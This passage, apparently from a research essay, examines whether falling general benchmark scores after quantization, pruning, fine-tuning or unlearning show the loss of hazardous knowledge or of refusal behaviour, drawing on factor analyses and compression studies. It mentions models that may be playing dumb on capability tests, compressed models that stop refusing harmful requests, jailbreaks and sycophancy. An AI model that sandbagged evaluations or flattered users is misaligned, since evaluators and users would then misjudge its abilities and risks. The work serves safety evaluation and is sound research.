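# Whether a Drop in General Benchmark Scores Shows the Loss of a Specific Safety-Relevant Ability

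## What a drop in benchmark scores is taken to show

A general benchmark is a test, or an average of several tests, of a language model's broad knowledge and reasoning. Researchers rerun these tests after they compress a model to fit cheaper hardware, retrain it for a particular job, or try to remove knowledge they consider dangerous. The altered model often scores lower than the original. People then draw conclusions from the drop about something the benchmark did not measure, such as whether the model can still help someone make a pathogen, or whether it still refuses to. An *intervention* is whatever altered the model or its use. The *target* is the specific ability or behaviour that someone claims was lost.

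The same five-point drop in a model's general benchmark scores can lead people to conclude either that the model is less dangerous or that its safeguards are weaker.

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, write that people ordinarily take a lower score to mean a less capable model, and that a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is "read as reassurance". Policy documents also use low scores this way. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has drafted an *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* for developers whose models trail the leaders. A developer that adopts it may treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk if the model scores below a threshold on general benchmarks, scores well below leading models and human experts on simple tests of hazardous abilities, and has had no special training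 on chemical or biological data. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, has a similar rule for models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of both general capabilities and the specific risk, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. Under both texts, a low general score is necessary but not sufficient, and METR concedes that simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for dangerous abilities.

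Commentators are quicker to infer that a weaker model is safer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it described the model as "less broadly capable" than its own Claude Mythos Preview. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, reasoned that if Mythos had not set off the company's risk thresholds, one could assume that Opus 4.7 should not either. (This compares two models, not one model before and after an intervention, but the inference is the same.) Anthropic also mentioned experiments during training to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, which is a different claim, that one ability fell more than the rest.

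A drop in general scores can seem alarming because safety training works by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and later changes to them can undo it. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned two small models, LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B, on harmless data such as school mathematics problems and code. Afterwards, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded more often. The paper treats this as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones. If forgetting is the cause, a drop in general scores looks like a symptom of it, and people naturally suspect that the safeguards have weakened too.

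### What a general benchmark measures

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, defines a benchmark dataset as a curated selection of questions and answers that gives an objective measure of performance. Two that recur in this literature are MMLU, which has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology, and GPQA Diamond, a smaller set of very hard science questions. The score on each is the share of correct answers.

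Kearns complains that researchers often report this share as if it were the capability itself. But one question can require several abilities. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, give the example of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, where a single question may require factual recall, command of language and more than one form of reasoning. The mixture also varies between questions. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a broad knowledge benchmark may include questions of pure recall, questions that require distinguishing two concepts, judgements of plausibility and problems with many steps. A fall of five points could therefore come from lost facts, weaker multi-step reasoning, or both. These losses would have different effects on a target ability such as finding flaws in software, which depends on some of those abilities more than others.

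Part of a benchmark score may not reflect ability. Kearns lists wrong answer keys as one reason and contamination as another, where test questions appeared in the training data and the model memorised the answers. If an intervention disturbs those memorised answers, the score falls even though the model never worked them out.

### Ability, behaviour and score

Ability, behaviour and score are easy to confuse. An ability is what a model can do, a behaviour, in the sense that matters for safety, is what it tends to do, and a score is the result of one test on one occasion.

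Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference between ability and tendency a mathematical form. For an ability of level $\theta$ and a task of difficulty $b$, the probability of success is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and $a$ sets how steeply it rises. More ability never hurts. For a tendency, success requires a level between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and so (leaving out a scaling factor) the probability is a product of two such curves:

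$$P \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Performance peaks at a moderate level of risk-taking and falls on either side. In one illustration, a model chooses between a certain \$10, an even chance of \$30, which is worth \$15 on average, and a 1% chance of \$500, which is worth \$5. An over-cautious model takes the certain \$10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, and both choose wrongly without making any arithmetic error. Refusal also works best at a moderate level, because a model that refuses too little helps attackers and one that refuses too much is useless to a nurse with a question about overdoses.

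As for the gap between ability and score, Jo and Wilson begin with the oldest model in educational testing, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. They argue that this is too simple for AI systems, whose scores also shift systematically with the wording of the question, with settings such as the randomness of the output, and with context such as the developer's standing instructions. For question $i$ they write

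$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i,$$

with $\theta_i$ for the underlying ability, $s$, $r$ and $g$ for those three influences, and $\epsilon_i$ for chance. A drop between two tests is a drop in the whole sum, and only a change in $\theta_i$ is a loss of ability. Keeping the wording identical does not fully solve the problem either, since the altered model may have become more sensitive to that same wording.

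Cognitive scientists make the same distinction between competence and performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives two examples: a student who cheats can do well in an exam without being competent, and a knowledgeable student who panics can do badly. The paper adds that researchers who study language models are used to doubting good results but seldom doubt bad ones. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that cannot answer in the format a test requires may still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. *Elicitation* is the use of better prompts, tools or training to get a model's best performance. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda, treated distinguishing a missing ability from one that the test failed to elicit as an open problem, and this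 remains a central difficulty for the reassuring inference.

### Hazardous abilities and protective behaviours

A *hazardous ability*, such as exploiting software flaws, is one whose loss would make a model safer. A *protective behaviour*, such as refusing harmful requests, is one whose loss would make it less safe. The Commission's chapter makes a roughly similar division, listing offensive cyber skill and weapons knowledge as capabilities, and lawlessness and a tendency to use capabilities harmfully as propensities.

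A 20-point drop is good news when it concerns a hazardous ability and bad news when it concerns a protective behaviour. The more serious mistakes are believing that a hazardous ability was lost when it wasn't and missing the loss of a protective behaviour.

Ability and tendency can be hard to separate. To refuse a disguised request for a weapon, a model needs the ability to recognise the request for what it is and the tendency to decline it. A badly damaged model might comply because it fails to recognise the request, but its answer might also be useless. Protective behaviour also has several parts. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) divides alignment into separate skills that can degrade independently during fine-tuning.

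### What lowers a score

Several kinds of intervention lower scores:

- Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, for instance in 4 bits each instead of 16.
- Pruning deletes weights, usually those that seem to contribute least.
- Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen body of data, and can overwrite what the model learned before.
- Unlearning is further training whose purpose is to remove chosen knowledge and leave the rest.
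- Added noise shifts the weights at random.
- Faults in the test setup, such as a length limit that cuts answers short or a grader that misreads their format, lower the score of a model that has not changed.

Changing how a model is used can also lower its scores. Gan and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, lowered a small model's reasoning score by at most 13.4 points. Random noise in the weights changed accuracy by less than a point until it passed some level, when accuracy suddenly collapsed. The noise therefore did not produce a usable model that was only moderately impaired.

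### General, specific and selective loss

A *general loss* is a decline across most of a model's abilities. A *specific loss* is a decline in the target ability, regardless of what happened to the others. A *selective loss* is a larger decline in the target ability than in comparable control tasks. The most informative control is an *adjacent* one, which is close to the target in subject and difficulty but outside what the intervention was supposed to affect. For example, if the target is virology, an adjacent control could be general microbiology. Four invented cases show how the scores can combine.

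| | Target kept | Target fallen |
|---|---|---|
| **General score kept** | No visible loss. A quantized model stays at 70% on MMLU and still solves 40% of a set of hacking exercises. | Specific loss, probably selective. Unlearning takes MMLU from 70% to 69% and a virology test from 65% to 35%. |
| **General score fallen** | Probable general loss, with the target spared. Fine-tuning on customer-service chats takes MMLU from 70% to 58%, and the model still refuses 96% of harmful requests. | Specific loss, with no sign that it is selective. Pruning takes MMLU from 70% to 45% and a virology test from 68% to 44%. |

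The pruned model causes the most confusion. It is much worse at virology than it was, but it is about equally worse at everything else, so the pruning did not affect virology specifically. That result may satisfy someone who only wants to know whether the model has become less dangerous, but it does not support a claim that the method removes virology and leaves the rest intact.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared the quality of models' text with their refusals after quantization. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one common 4-bit method cut refusals of harmful requests by about 62 percentage points while a standard measure of text quality rose by about 8. In a small Qwen model, quality and safety both collapsed. Someone who checked only text quality would therefore notice a problem with the Qwen model but miss the Llama model's loss of refusals.

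Averages make the table harder to apply. An unlearning method that removed most of a model's knowledge of biology would barely change its MMLU score, because biology is a small part of MMLU, so the "probably" in the top right cell depends on adjacent controls. An average over eight benchmarks can also drop five points because one benchmark dropped 40 and the rest didn't change, which isn't a general loss. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares training interventions by the misaligned behaviour that follows. To check whether general damage could explain the differences, it runs eight benchmarks and sensibly reports each score as well as the mean. Most scores stayed within a narrow band, so a severe general decline is an unlikely explanation.

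### Guessing and the floor

Raw percentages on multiple-choice tests flatter a weak model. Suppose that a model has the answer to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses at random on the others. Its accuracy is then $k + (1-k) \times \text{chance}$, and solving for $k$ gives the correction for guessing:

$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}.$$

With four options, chance accuracy is 0.25. Correcting for chance turns an accuracy of 70% into (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60, and 45% into (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.27. The pruned model therefore lost about 56% of its above-chance score on MMLU, although its raw score fell by only about a third (25 points out of 70). Its virology score, corrected in the same way, fell from 0.57 to 0.25, which is also a loss of about 56%.

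The correction for guessing matters most when two tests differ in format, since a score of 45% corresponds to 0.39 on a test with ten options but 0.27 on a test with four. It is rough because it treats partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out two options and guess between the others, as full knowledge of fewer questions. It has no obvious use for refusal rates, which have no chance level to subtract.

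Once a model's score falls to chance, the test can't measure any further loss of ability. This is the *floor effect*. For example, if the original model gets only 30% on a hard four-option virology test, an intervention that removes all the relevant knowledge will lower the score by only five points, to about 25%. An easier general benchmark may drop by 25 points, so comparing the two drops would wrongly suggest that the intervention largely spared virology. If the virology test has only 100 questions, the standard error from guessing alone is about four points, so even the original 30% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

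The floor can differ from 25%, because a model that always gives the same letter scores the share of questions for which that letter is correct. Gan and colleagues used training to lower a model's reasoning score until it answered D almost regardless of the question. Its accuracy settled at 23.7%, the share of Ds in the answer key. They note that the score then mostly reflects how the options are arranged. Refusal tests can also miss changes at the top of the scale, since a model that refuses every crude request before and after an intervention may have become easier to fool with subtle ones.

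### Four views of the inference

One view is that a general drop shows a decline in every ability, including hazardous ones, because a *common factor*, a single statistical variable, accounts for much of the variation in scores across many benchmarks. A second view is that safety behaviour changes separately from general scores, so a fall in MMLU is poor evidence of either more or fewer refusals. A third, drawing on unlearning results, is that a general drop weakens a claim of selective loss, since broad damage would have lowered the target score anyway. A fourth is that the model may still have an ability despite a low score, and that stronger elicitation or a *recovery test*, a low-effort attempt to restore the lost score, could bring it back.

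## The case that a general drop lowers every ability

One reason to expect a general drop to lower every ability is that nearly everything a language model does depends on parsing the request, keeping track of what it has already written and staying on the subject until the task ends. A model that can't do these things can't write working malware or answer questions about history. If an intervention leaves a model producing gibberish, we can conclude without a virology test that it would be little use to a bioterrorist.

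Milder damage makes the argument less certain, although long tasks can magnify it. Suppose a task has 50 steps, an error at any step ruins the result, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 61% of the time ($0.99^{50}$). At 95% per step, it completes the task only 8% of the time. On a test of single steps, the same damage would lower the score by only four percentage points. Real systems notice and fix some of their mistakes, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but a long cyber attack would probably still suffer more than a quiz. The effect is weaker for short tasks, so a model that can no longer finish a long proof may still recall a dangerous fact in one sentence.

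Most interventions that people argue about leave the model coherent. For those, the view relies on the fact that models with lower scores on one benchmark usually have lower scores on the others.

### Scores that rise and fall together

People's scores on very different mental tests are also positively correlated. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this in 1904 and proposed that a single variable, which he called *g*, explained the correlations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the idea to language models, treating benchmarks as the tests and models as the test-takers.

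The method, *principal component analysis*, starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't dominate. The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the *first component*. If all the scores were perfectly correlated, one number per model would reproduce the whole table, and the first component would account for 100% of the variance, compared with about 20% for five uncorrelated benchmarks.

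For $K$ benchmarks that all correlate with one another at $r$, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}.$$

The share is therefore roughly the average correlation in another form. An average correlation of 0.71 among five benchmarks gives a share of 77%, which makes the relationship seem stronger.

Krakauer's table covers 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, and 14 benchmarks. More than half of its cells are empty because developers stop reporting old benchmarks as they adopt new ones. Eight benchmarks overlapped enough for Krakauer to compare them in pairs. All 28 correlations were positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.82. Nineteen models had complete scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two mathematics tests (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and a coding test, HumanEval. The first component accounted for 90% of the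 variance in these scores, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of mental tests in people.

Some of that 90% arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend over time, the first component's share fell to 77%. Progress has probably not followed a straight line, so the 77% may still include some effect of release date, but that effect seems unlikely to explain all of it.

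The common factor may also be getting weaker. On four of the five benchmarks (all but GPQA Diamond), the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among models released since September 2024, when systems that reason at length before answering began to appear. The 64% is very weak evidence because it comes from only four models. With as many benchmarks as models, Krakauer could not run the significance test for that period, and in the periods where the test was possible, it never confirmed a second factor. A fall from 92% to 77% on all five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, is somewhat better evidence. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers starting to specialise instead of all following the same recipe. If that is right, a general score is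 a worse guide to any particular ability than it was in 2023.

In Krakauer's data, the coding test HumanEval and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro also had almost no correlation (0.04). That figure may rest on as few as five models, so it could easily be a fluke. Still, it gives some reason for caution about inferring a loss of hacking skill from a knowledge test.

### One factor or several

Principal component analysis treats all variation as shared. As Kearns explains, it has no separate term for the quirks of a single benchmark, such as an odd answer format, so they end up in the estimate of ability. *Factor analysis* gives each benchmark its own error term and identifies the variation that the benchmarks share.

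In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks. They kept only factors stronger than random data would produce, which left one that accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark's *loading*, meaning its correlation with this common factor, was above 0.76. The analysis used a much larger sample than Krakauer's and supports the same conclusion.

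They then gave three tests adapted from clinical psychology to up to ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, as the common-factor view predicts. But scores on one component, an image version of Raven's matrices in which the task is to complete a grid of shapes, correlated with the general average at only 0.09. That estimate is very imprecise because so few models were tested, but the standard benchmarks are mostly tests of text and may correlate partly because they resemble one another. The data therefore do not support the claim that a general drop lowers every ability.

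Kearns doubts that the dominant factor is an ability. An ordinary factor analysis of scores from 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, produced one factor with 72% of the shared variance. That factor tracked the models' parameter counts. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. An alternative analysis, which included size and assumed an S-shaped relation between ability and score, found two factors of similar importance, at 41% and 36%, instead of one dominant factor. Kearns concludes that the general factor was largely a stand-in for size.

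This conclusion seems too strong. The S-shaped curve apparently caused most of the split in the dominant factor, because Kearns got almost the same split (41% and 37%) using the curve without any information about size. The average correlation of 0.48 after controlling for size is also still substantial.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from the same public leaderboard, using answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures. A single general factor predicted held-out answers fairly well, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A *bifactor* structure, with one general factor plus one specific to each benchmark, reached 0.95. Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, also reached 0.95, but they were the worst of the six structures at reproducing the correlations between questions.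 Hardy and colleagues therefore call a purely one-factor account "untenable" but maintain that a strong general factor is real and stable.

The specific factors matter because training can raise one while lowering another. In the same analysis, models with the formatting typical of instruction tuning scored much higher on the factor specific to following instructions and lower on the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning over long narratives. The MuSR estimate was considerably less reliable. Different people had also trained the models in different ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the tuning caused the difference.

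Krakauer likewise looked for structure beneath the common factor, by removing the first component and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24, and Krakauer interprets them as trade-offs in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. But arithmetic alone would produce that mean. The first component is close to an equally weighted average of the five scores, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that must add up to roughly zero. That forces their average correlation to about −1/4, whatever the models' abilities. The positive correlations are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests clusters of related abilities below the general one.

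### Which safety tests track general capability

None of the benchmarks so far measures a hazardous ability or a protective behaviour, so the inference needs a link between general scores and one or the other. In the best-known attempt to supply that link, *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They computed the first principal component of 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks (71% of the variance) and used it as each model's capability score. They then correlated that score with results on a range of safety benchmarks, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

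Ren and colleagues found that scores on many supposed safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.822 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 0.812 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

The two halves of BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people from different social groups, correlate with general capability in opposite directions. In the disambiguated half, the passage contains the answer and a model mainly has to read it correctly. Scores on this half had a 76.8% correlation with capability. In the ambiguous half, the passage doesn't settle the question and the model has to avoid relying on a stereotype. Scores there had a correlation of −37.3%. Ren and colleagues argue from cases like this that intuition is a poor guide to which tests track capability and that researchers should measure the correlation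 every time.

Results on tests of behaviour mostly resembled those on the ambiguous half. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer, correlated with capability at −66.8%, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Resistance to three kinds of *jailbreak* (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) correlated with capability at between −28% and −43%. With 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 39% in either direction can't be distinguished from zero at the usual significance level, so two of the three jailbreak results could be noise.

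The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that would help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyber attacks. More capable models knew more of this material. Ren and colleagues report correlations with general capability of −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cyber, which are negative because the scale is reversed. A typical capability benchmark in their data would correlate with the first component at about 0.84 (the square root of 0.71), so the three WMDP tests were about as strongly correlated with general capability as a typical capability benchmark.

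This is the most direct support for the reassuring inference, but it has limits. The models were from the generation of Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, and current systems are far more capable. WMDP also shares its multiple-choice format with several of the benchmarks behind the capability score, which alone would raise the correlation somewhat. And it tests a model's knowledge, which may differ from what the model can help someone do.

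The same data barely support the first view for protective behaviours. If anything, less capable models in this sample were slightly harder to jailbreak.

### What the correlation predicts

A simple factor model turns these correlations into predictions. Let $B$ be a model's benchmark score and $T$ its score on the target, both in standard deviations from the average model. Each is the sum of a part due to the common factor $g$ and a part specific to that test:

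$$B = \lambda_B\, g + u_B, \qquad T = \lambda_T\, g + u_T.$$

Here $\lambda_B$ and $\lambda_T$ are the loadings, and $u_B$ and $u_T$ are unrelated to $g$ and to each other. The correlation between the two tests is then the product of their loadings, which is 0.81 if both loadings are 0.9. Loadings of 0.9 are favourable to the case but not absurd. Krakauer's five benchmarks had loadings of roughly 0.93 to 0.98, and the lowest that Haznitrama and colleagues found was a little over 0.76.

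A model that is 2 standard deviations below average on the benchmark has an expected target score $0.81 \times 2 = 1.62$ standard deviations below average. Target scores for such models have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.81^2} = 0.59$ around that value. If they follow a bell curve, 95% of these models will be between 0.47 and 2.77 standard deviations below average on the target, and about 3 in 1,000 will be above average. Someone who knows nothing else about the model therefore has good reason to expect it to be bad at the target task.

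The prediction depends heavily on the correlation. The table shows the same calculation for a model whose general capability is 2 standard deviations below average, using some of the results from *Safetywashing*. The predictions are rough because the calculation treats the paper's rank correlations as ordinary ones.

| Target | Correlation with general score | Expected position on target | 95% range |
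|---|---|---|---|
| Example above, both loadings 0.9 | 0.81 | −1.62 | −2.77 to −0.47 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 0.875 | −1.75 | −2.70 to −0.80 |
| BBQ Disambiguated | 0.768 | −1.54 | −2.79 to −0.28 |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −0.314 | +0.63 | −1.23 to +2.49 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | −0.668 | +1.34 | −0.12 to +2.79 |

The ranges are too narrow because they treat each correlation as exactly known. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.875 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.74 to 0.94.

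Two standard deviations is also a very large difference. In Ren and colleagues' data, the gap between Llama-3 70B and Llama-2 7B, a model a tenth of the size and a generation older, is about 2.2 standard deviations. An intervention that takes a few points off MMLU moves a model by a small fraction of that, and at that scale the correlation predicts almost nothing about any single model. If the benchmark score is 0.3 standard deviations below average, the expected target score is 0.24 below average, and the 95% range runs from 1.39 below to 0.91 above.

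### Differences between models and changes to one model

The main objection to the first view is that it uses these correlations, which compare different models, to infer what happens to one model when somebody alters it. Taller adults tend to be heavier, for example, but losing weight does not make an adult shorter.

The factor model makes the objection precise. Write $\Delta$ for the change in a quantity from before the intervention to after it. Then

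$$\Delta B = \lambda_B\, \Delta g + \Delta u_B, \qquad \Delta T = \lambda_T\, \Delta g + \Delta u_T.$$

Suppose that the benchmark score falls by 2, both loadings are 0.9, and nothing specific to the target changes. If the whole drop came through the common factor, then $\Delta g = -2/0.9 = -2.22$, and the target also falls by $0.9 \times 2.22 = 2$. If the common factor did not move and the benchmark-specific part fell by 2, the target doesn't change.

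The benchmark result is the same in both cases, and no correlation across models, however high, can distinguish them. The correlation gives the loadings and shows how much the specific parts usually differ between models, but it doesn't show how a particular intervention divides its damage between $\Delta g$ and $\Delta u_B$. The target can also change while the benchmark score stays the same, if only $\Delta u_T$ changes. Unlearning is meant to do this, and something similar seems to have happened by accident to refusals in Kadadekar's quantized Llama model.

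Krakauer's reasons for caution about the correlations strengthen the objection. Developers design each model to improve on the last, so later models are better than early ones at almost everything. Quantizing a 2025 model does not turn it into a 2023 model. Models also train on overlapping collections of internet text, so two abilities may have improved together because newer collections contained more material relevant to both. Fine-tuning a model on customer-service chats does not remove that material from its training history. Developers also deliberately try to raise scores on known benchmarks. If a company has separate teams improving mathematics and coding in the same year, the scores will correlate even if the two abilities share no mechanism.

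To the extent that the common factor stands for the number of parameters, as Kearns believes, it is also unclear how fine-tuning could lower it, since fine-tuning doesn't change that number. Pruning does reduce the number, but it deletes parts of a finished model, which is not the same as training a smaller one. Kearns states that the analysis is purely observational and supports no causal claims, and suggests follow-up experiments that intervene on the circuits inside a model.

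Krakauer separates two meanings of a common factor such as Spearman's *g*. It can be a statistical summary of the correlations between scores, or an actual capacity that causes them. If models have some shared machinery for inference that every benchmark depends on, damage to that machinery should lower every score, and $\Delta g$ describes a real event. But correlations can also arise without any such machinery. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each mental test draws on a sample of many small processes and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. On that account, an intervention lowers scores only on the tests that use the processes it damaged.

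Krakauer's own verdict is mixed. Krakauer tested whether the structure under the common factor was stable by comparing the correlations left after subtracting that factor in two consecutive periods. Four of six pairs of benchmarks kept the same sign, which would suggest something real in how the models work. But all four correlations were negative, and the subtraction tends to produce negative correlations anyway. With seven or eight models in each period, it remains unclear what the common factor is.

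### The best reply

A defender of the first view can accept all of this and still argue that the drop is evidence of damage to the target. The case with no damage to the target requires the part of the score specific to one benchmark to fall by 2. With a loading of 0.9, that part has a standard deviation across models of only $\sqrt{1 - 0.81} = 0.44$. A fall of 2 is more than four times as large, and ordinary models would almost never differ that much in this part. Without a particular reason to suspect a benchmark-specific fall, a fall in the common factor is the more likely explanation.

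The obvious objection is that models altered by an intervention aren't drawn from the population of ordinary models. A formatting fault or the loss of memorised answers can lower a score without weakening any ability. This objection seems decisive to me for a single benchmark.

A drop in scores is much harder to attribute to test-specific changes when many different benchmarks fall together. Suppose that ten tests, each with a loading of 0.9, drop by an average of 2 standard deviations. If their specific changes are independent and about as large as the usual differences between models, those changes mostly cancel in the average, and the common factor must have fallen by between 1.9 and 2.5. Otherwise, ten separate things went wrong at once, or one fault, such as a length limit, affected all ten tests. Evaluators can check for such a fault. They can also check whether each benchmark fell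 in proportion to its loading, as it should if the common factor fell.

The target still has its own term, $\Delta u_T$, so the reply depends on what the target is. Suppose it is hazardous knowledge of the kind that WMDP tests, and the intervention wasn't designed to raise or lower it. This knowledge has a high loading on the general factor, and we have no particular reason to expect random damage to improve a model's virology while everything around it gets worse. A large, broad and even drop is good evidence that the hazardous knowledge has also fallen, by roughly as much as everything else. Such a fall would count as a specific loss, but the drop doesn't support a claim that the loss was selective.

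The reply is much weaker if the intervention was narrow, or if the model had extra training on the hazardous task, because $\Delta u_T$ could then be large and positive. It also fails for refusals. If resistance to jailbreaks has a loading of around −0.3 on the common factor, as the 2024 data loosely suggest, a fall of 2.2 in that factor predicts a slight improvement in resistance, and the intervention's direct effect on the refusal training could easily outweigh that improvement.

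## The case that safety behaviour changes separately from general scores

The weak correlations between general capability and resistance to jailbreaks, like the strong correlations for hazardous knowledge, come from comparing models that can differ in training data, parameter count and developer. Compressing a single model is a better test because it keeps all three the same. A researcher can store the model's weights at 8 bits, then 5, then 3, and measure general performance and safety behaviour at each step. Any difference then comes from the compression or from the test itself.

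Such experiments can test whether a steady general score means the safeguards survived and whether a lower score means they weakened. Most compression studies bear on the first question, and a few results bear on the second.

### Compressed models that stopped refusing

The most direct evidence comes from Kadadekar, who tested six models of up to 7 billion parameters: two sizes each of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, plus Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. Of the 45 compressed versions, 34 used GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, and went down in steps from 8 bits to about 2. The other 11 used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that store weights in 4 bits and use sample text to limit the damage from rounding.

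Kadadekar measured quality mainly with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a model's answer with that of a reference answer. Kadadekar also used a count of shared word sequences and a coherence score. The safety tests covered refusals of harmful requests, jailbreaks, common misconceptions and social bias. A version counted as a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusals fell by at least 10. Nine versions met that definition, and a tenth just missed it. The changes below are in percentage points, and the quality changes are in BERTScore.

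| Model | Compression | Quality | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
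| Qwen 2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |

In five of the ten cases, quality and refusals moved in opposite directions. Someone who tested safety only if quality looked doubtful would probably have approved all ten.

The graded GGUF series gives much weaker support than AWQ and GPTQ do. Only 3 of the 34 GGUF versions are in the table, all at 2 or 3 bits, compared with 7 of the 11 others. The AWQ and GPTQ versions also ran in different software, and their baselines seem to have come from the GGUF series. If the two setups formatted requests differently, that alone could have changed how often a model refused. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) cites evidence that departing from a model's usual chat format can work as a jailbreak. I suspect some such difference because an 8-point rise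 in quality is a strange result of reducing precision. A quality check would have missed the lost refusals either way, but compression may not be their only cause.

The measured change in refusals also depends on how they are counted. Kadadekar had one language model judge the answers and a second, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 of them. The two agreed on 89.9%, and Kadadekar reports that all ten cases remained under the second set of labels. But by the first judge's labels, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 8.2 points at the 3-bit level, which is below the study's own cut-off and well below the 13.6 in the table. The largest AWQ and GPTQ changes were still above 50 points by the same labels, so they are much harder to attribute to the counting method.

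Kadadekar also calculated, for each model, how each quality measure correlated with each safety measure across compression levels. All 36 pairings were positive in some models and negative in others. If the sign in each of the six models were a coin toss, a pairing would be mixed 97% of the time ($1 - 2/2^6$), so about 35 of the 36 would be mixed by chance. The result counts against a strong and consistent relation, but noise could easily hide a weak one. Kadadekar accepts that these correlations have little statistical power and relies on the individual cases instead.

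The paper cites equivalence testing, a formal way to show that two results are close enough to treat as the same, but Kadadekar did not run such a test, so "stable" quality scores are only scores whose measured change was small. BERTScore measures text quality and is not a general benchmark. The models also answered MMLU questions, but the paper doesn't report how those scores changed. It therefore shows that text quality is a poor guide to refusals, but we would need other evidence to say the same of MMLU scores.

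### How an average can stay still while the answers change

That evidence begins with Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, who compared compressed models with their originals question by question. They call it a *flip* when an answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, including MMLU, accuracy changed by at most 2%. Yet five of the six methods produced many flips, up to 13.6% of answers. (Later papers often give the range as 5 to 13.6%. Dutta and colleagues themselves write of flips of 5% or more, and give 13.6% as the maximum.)

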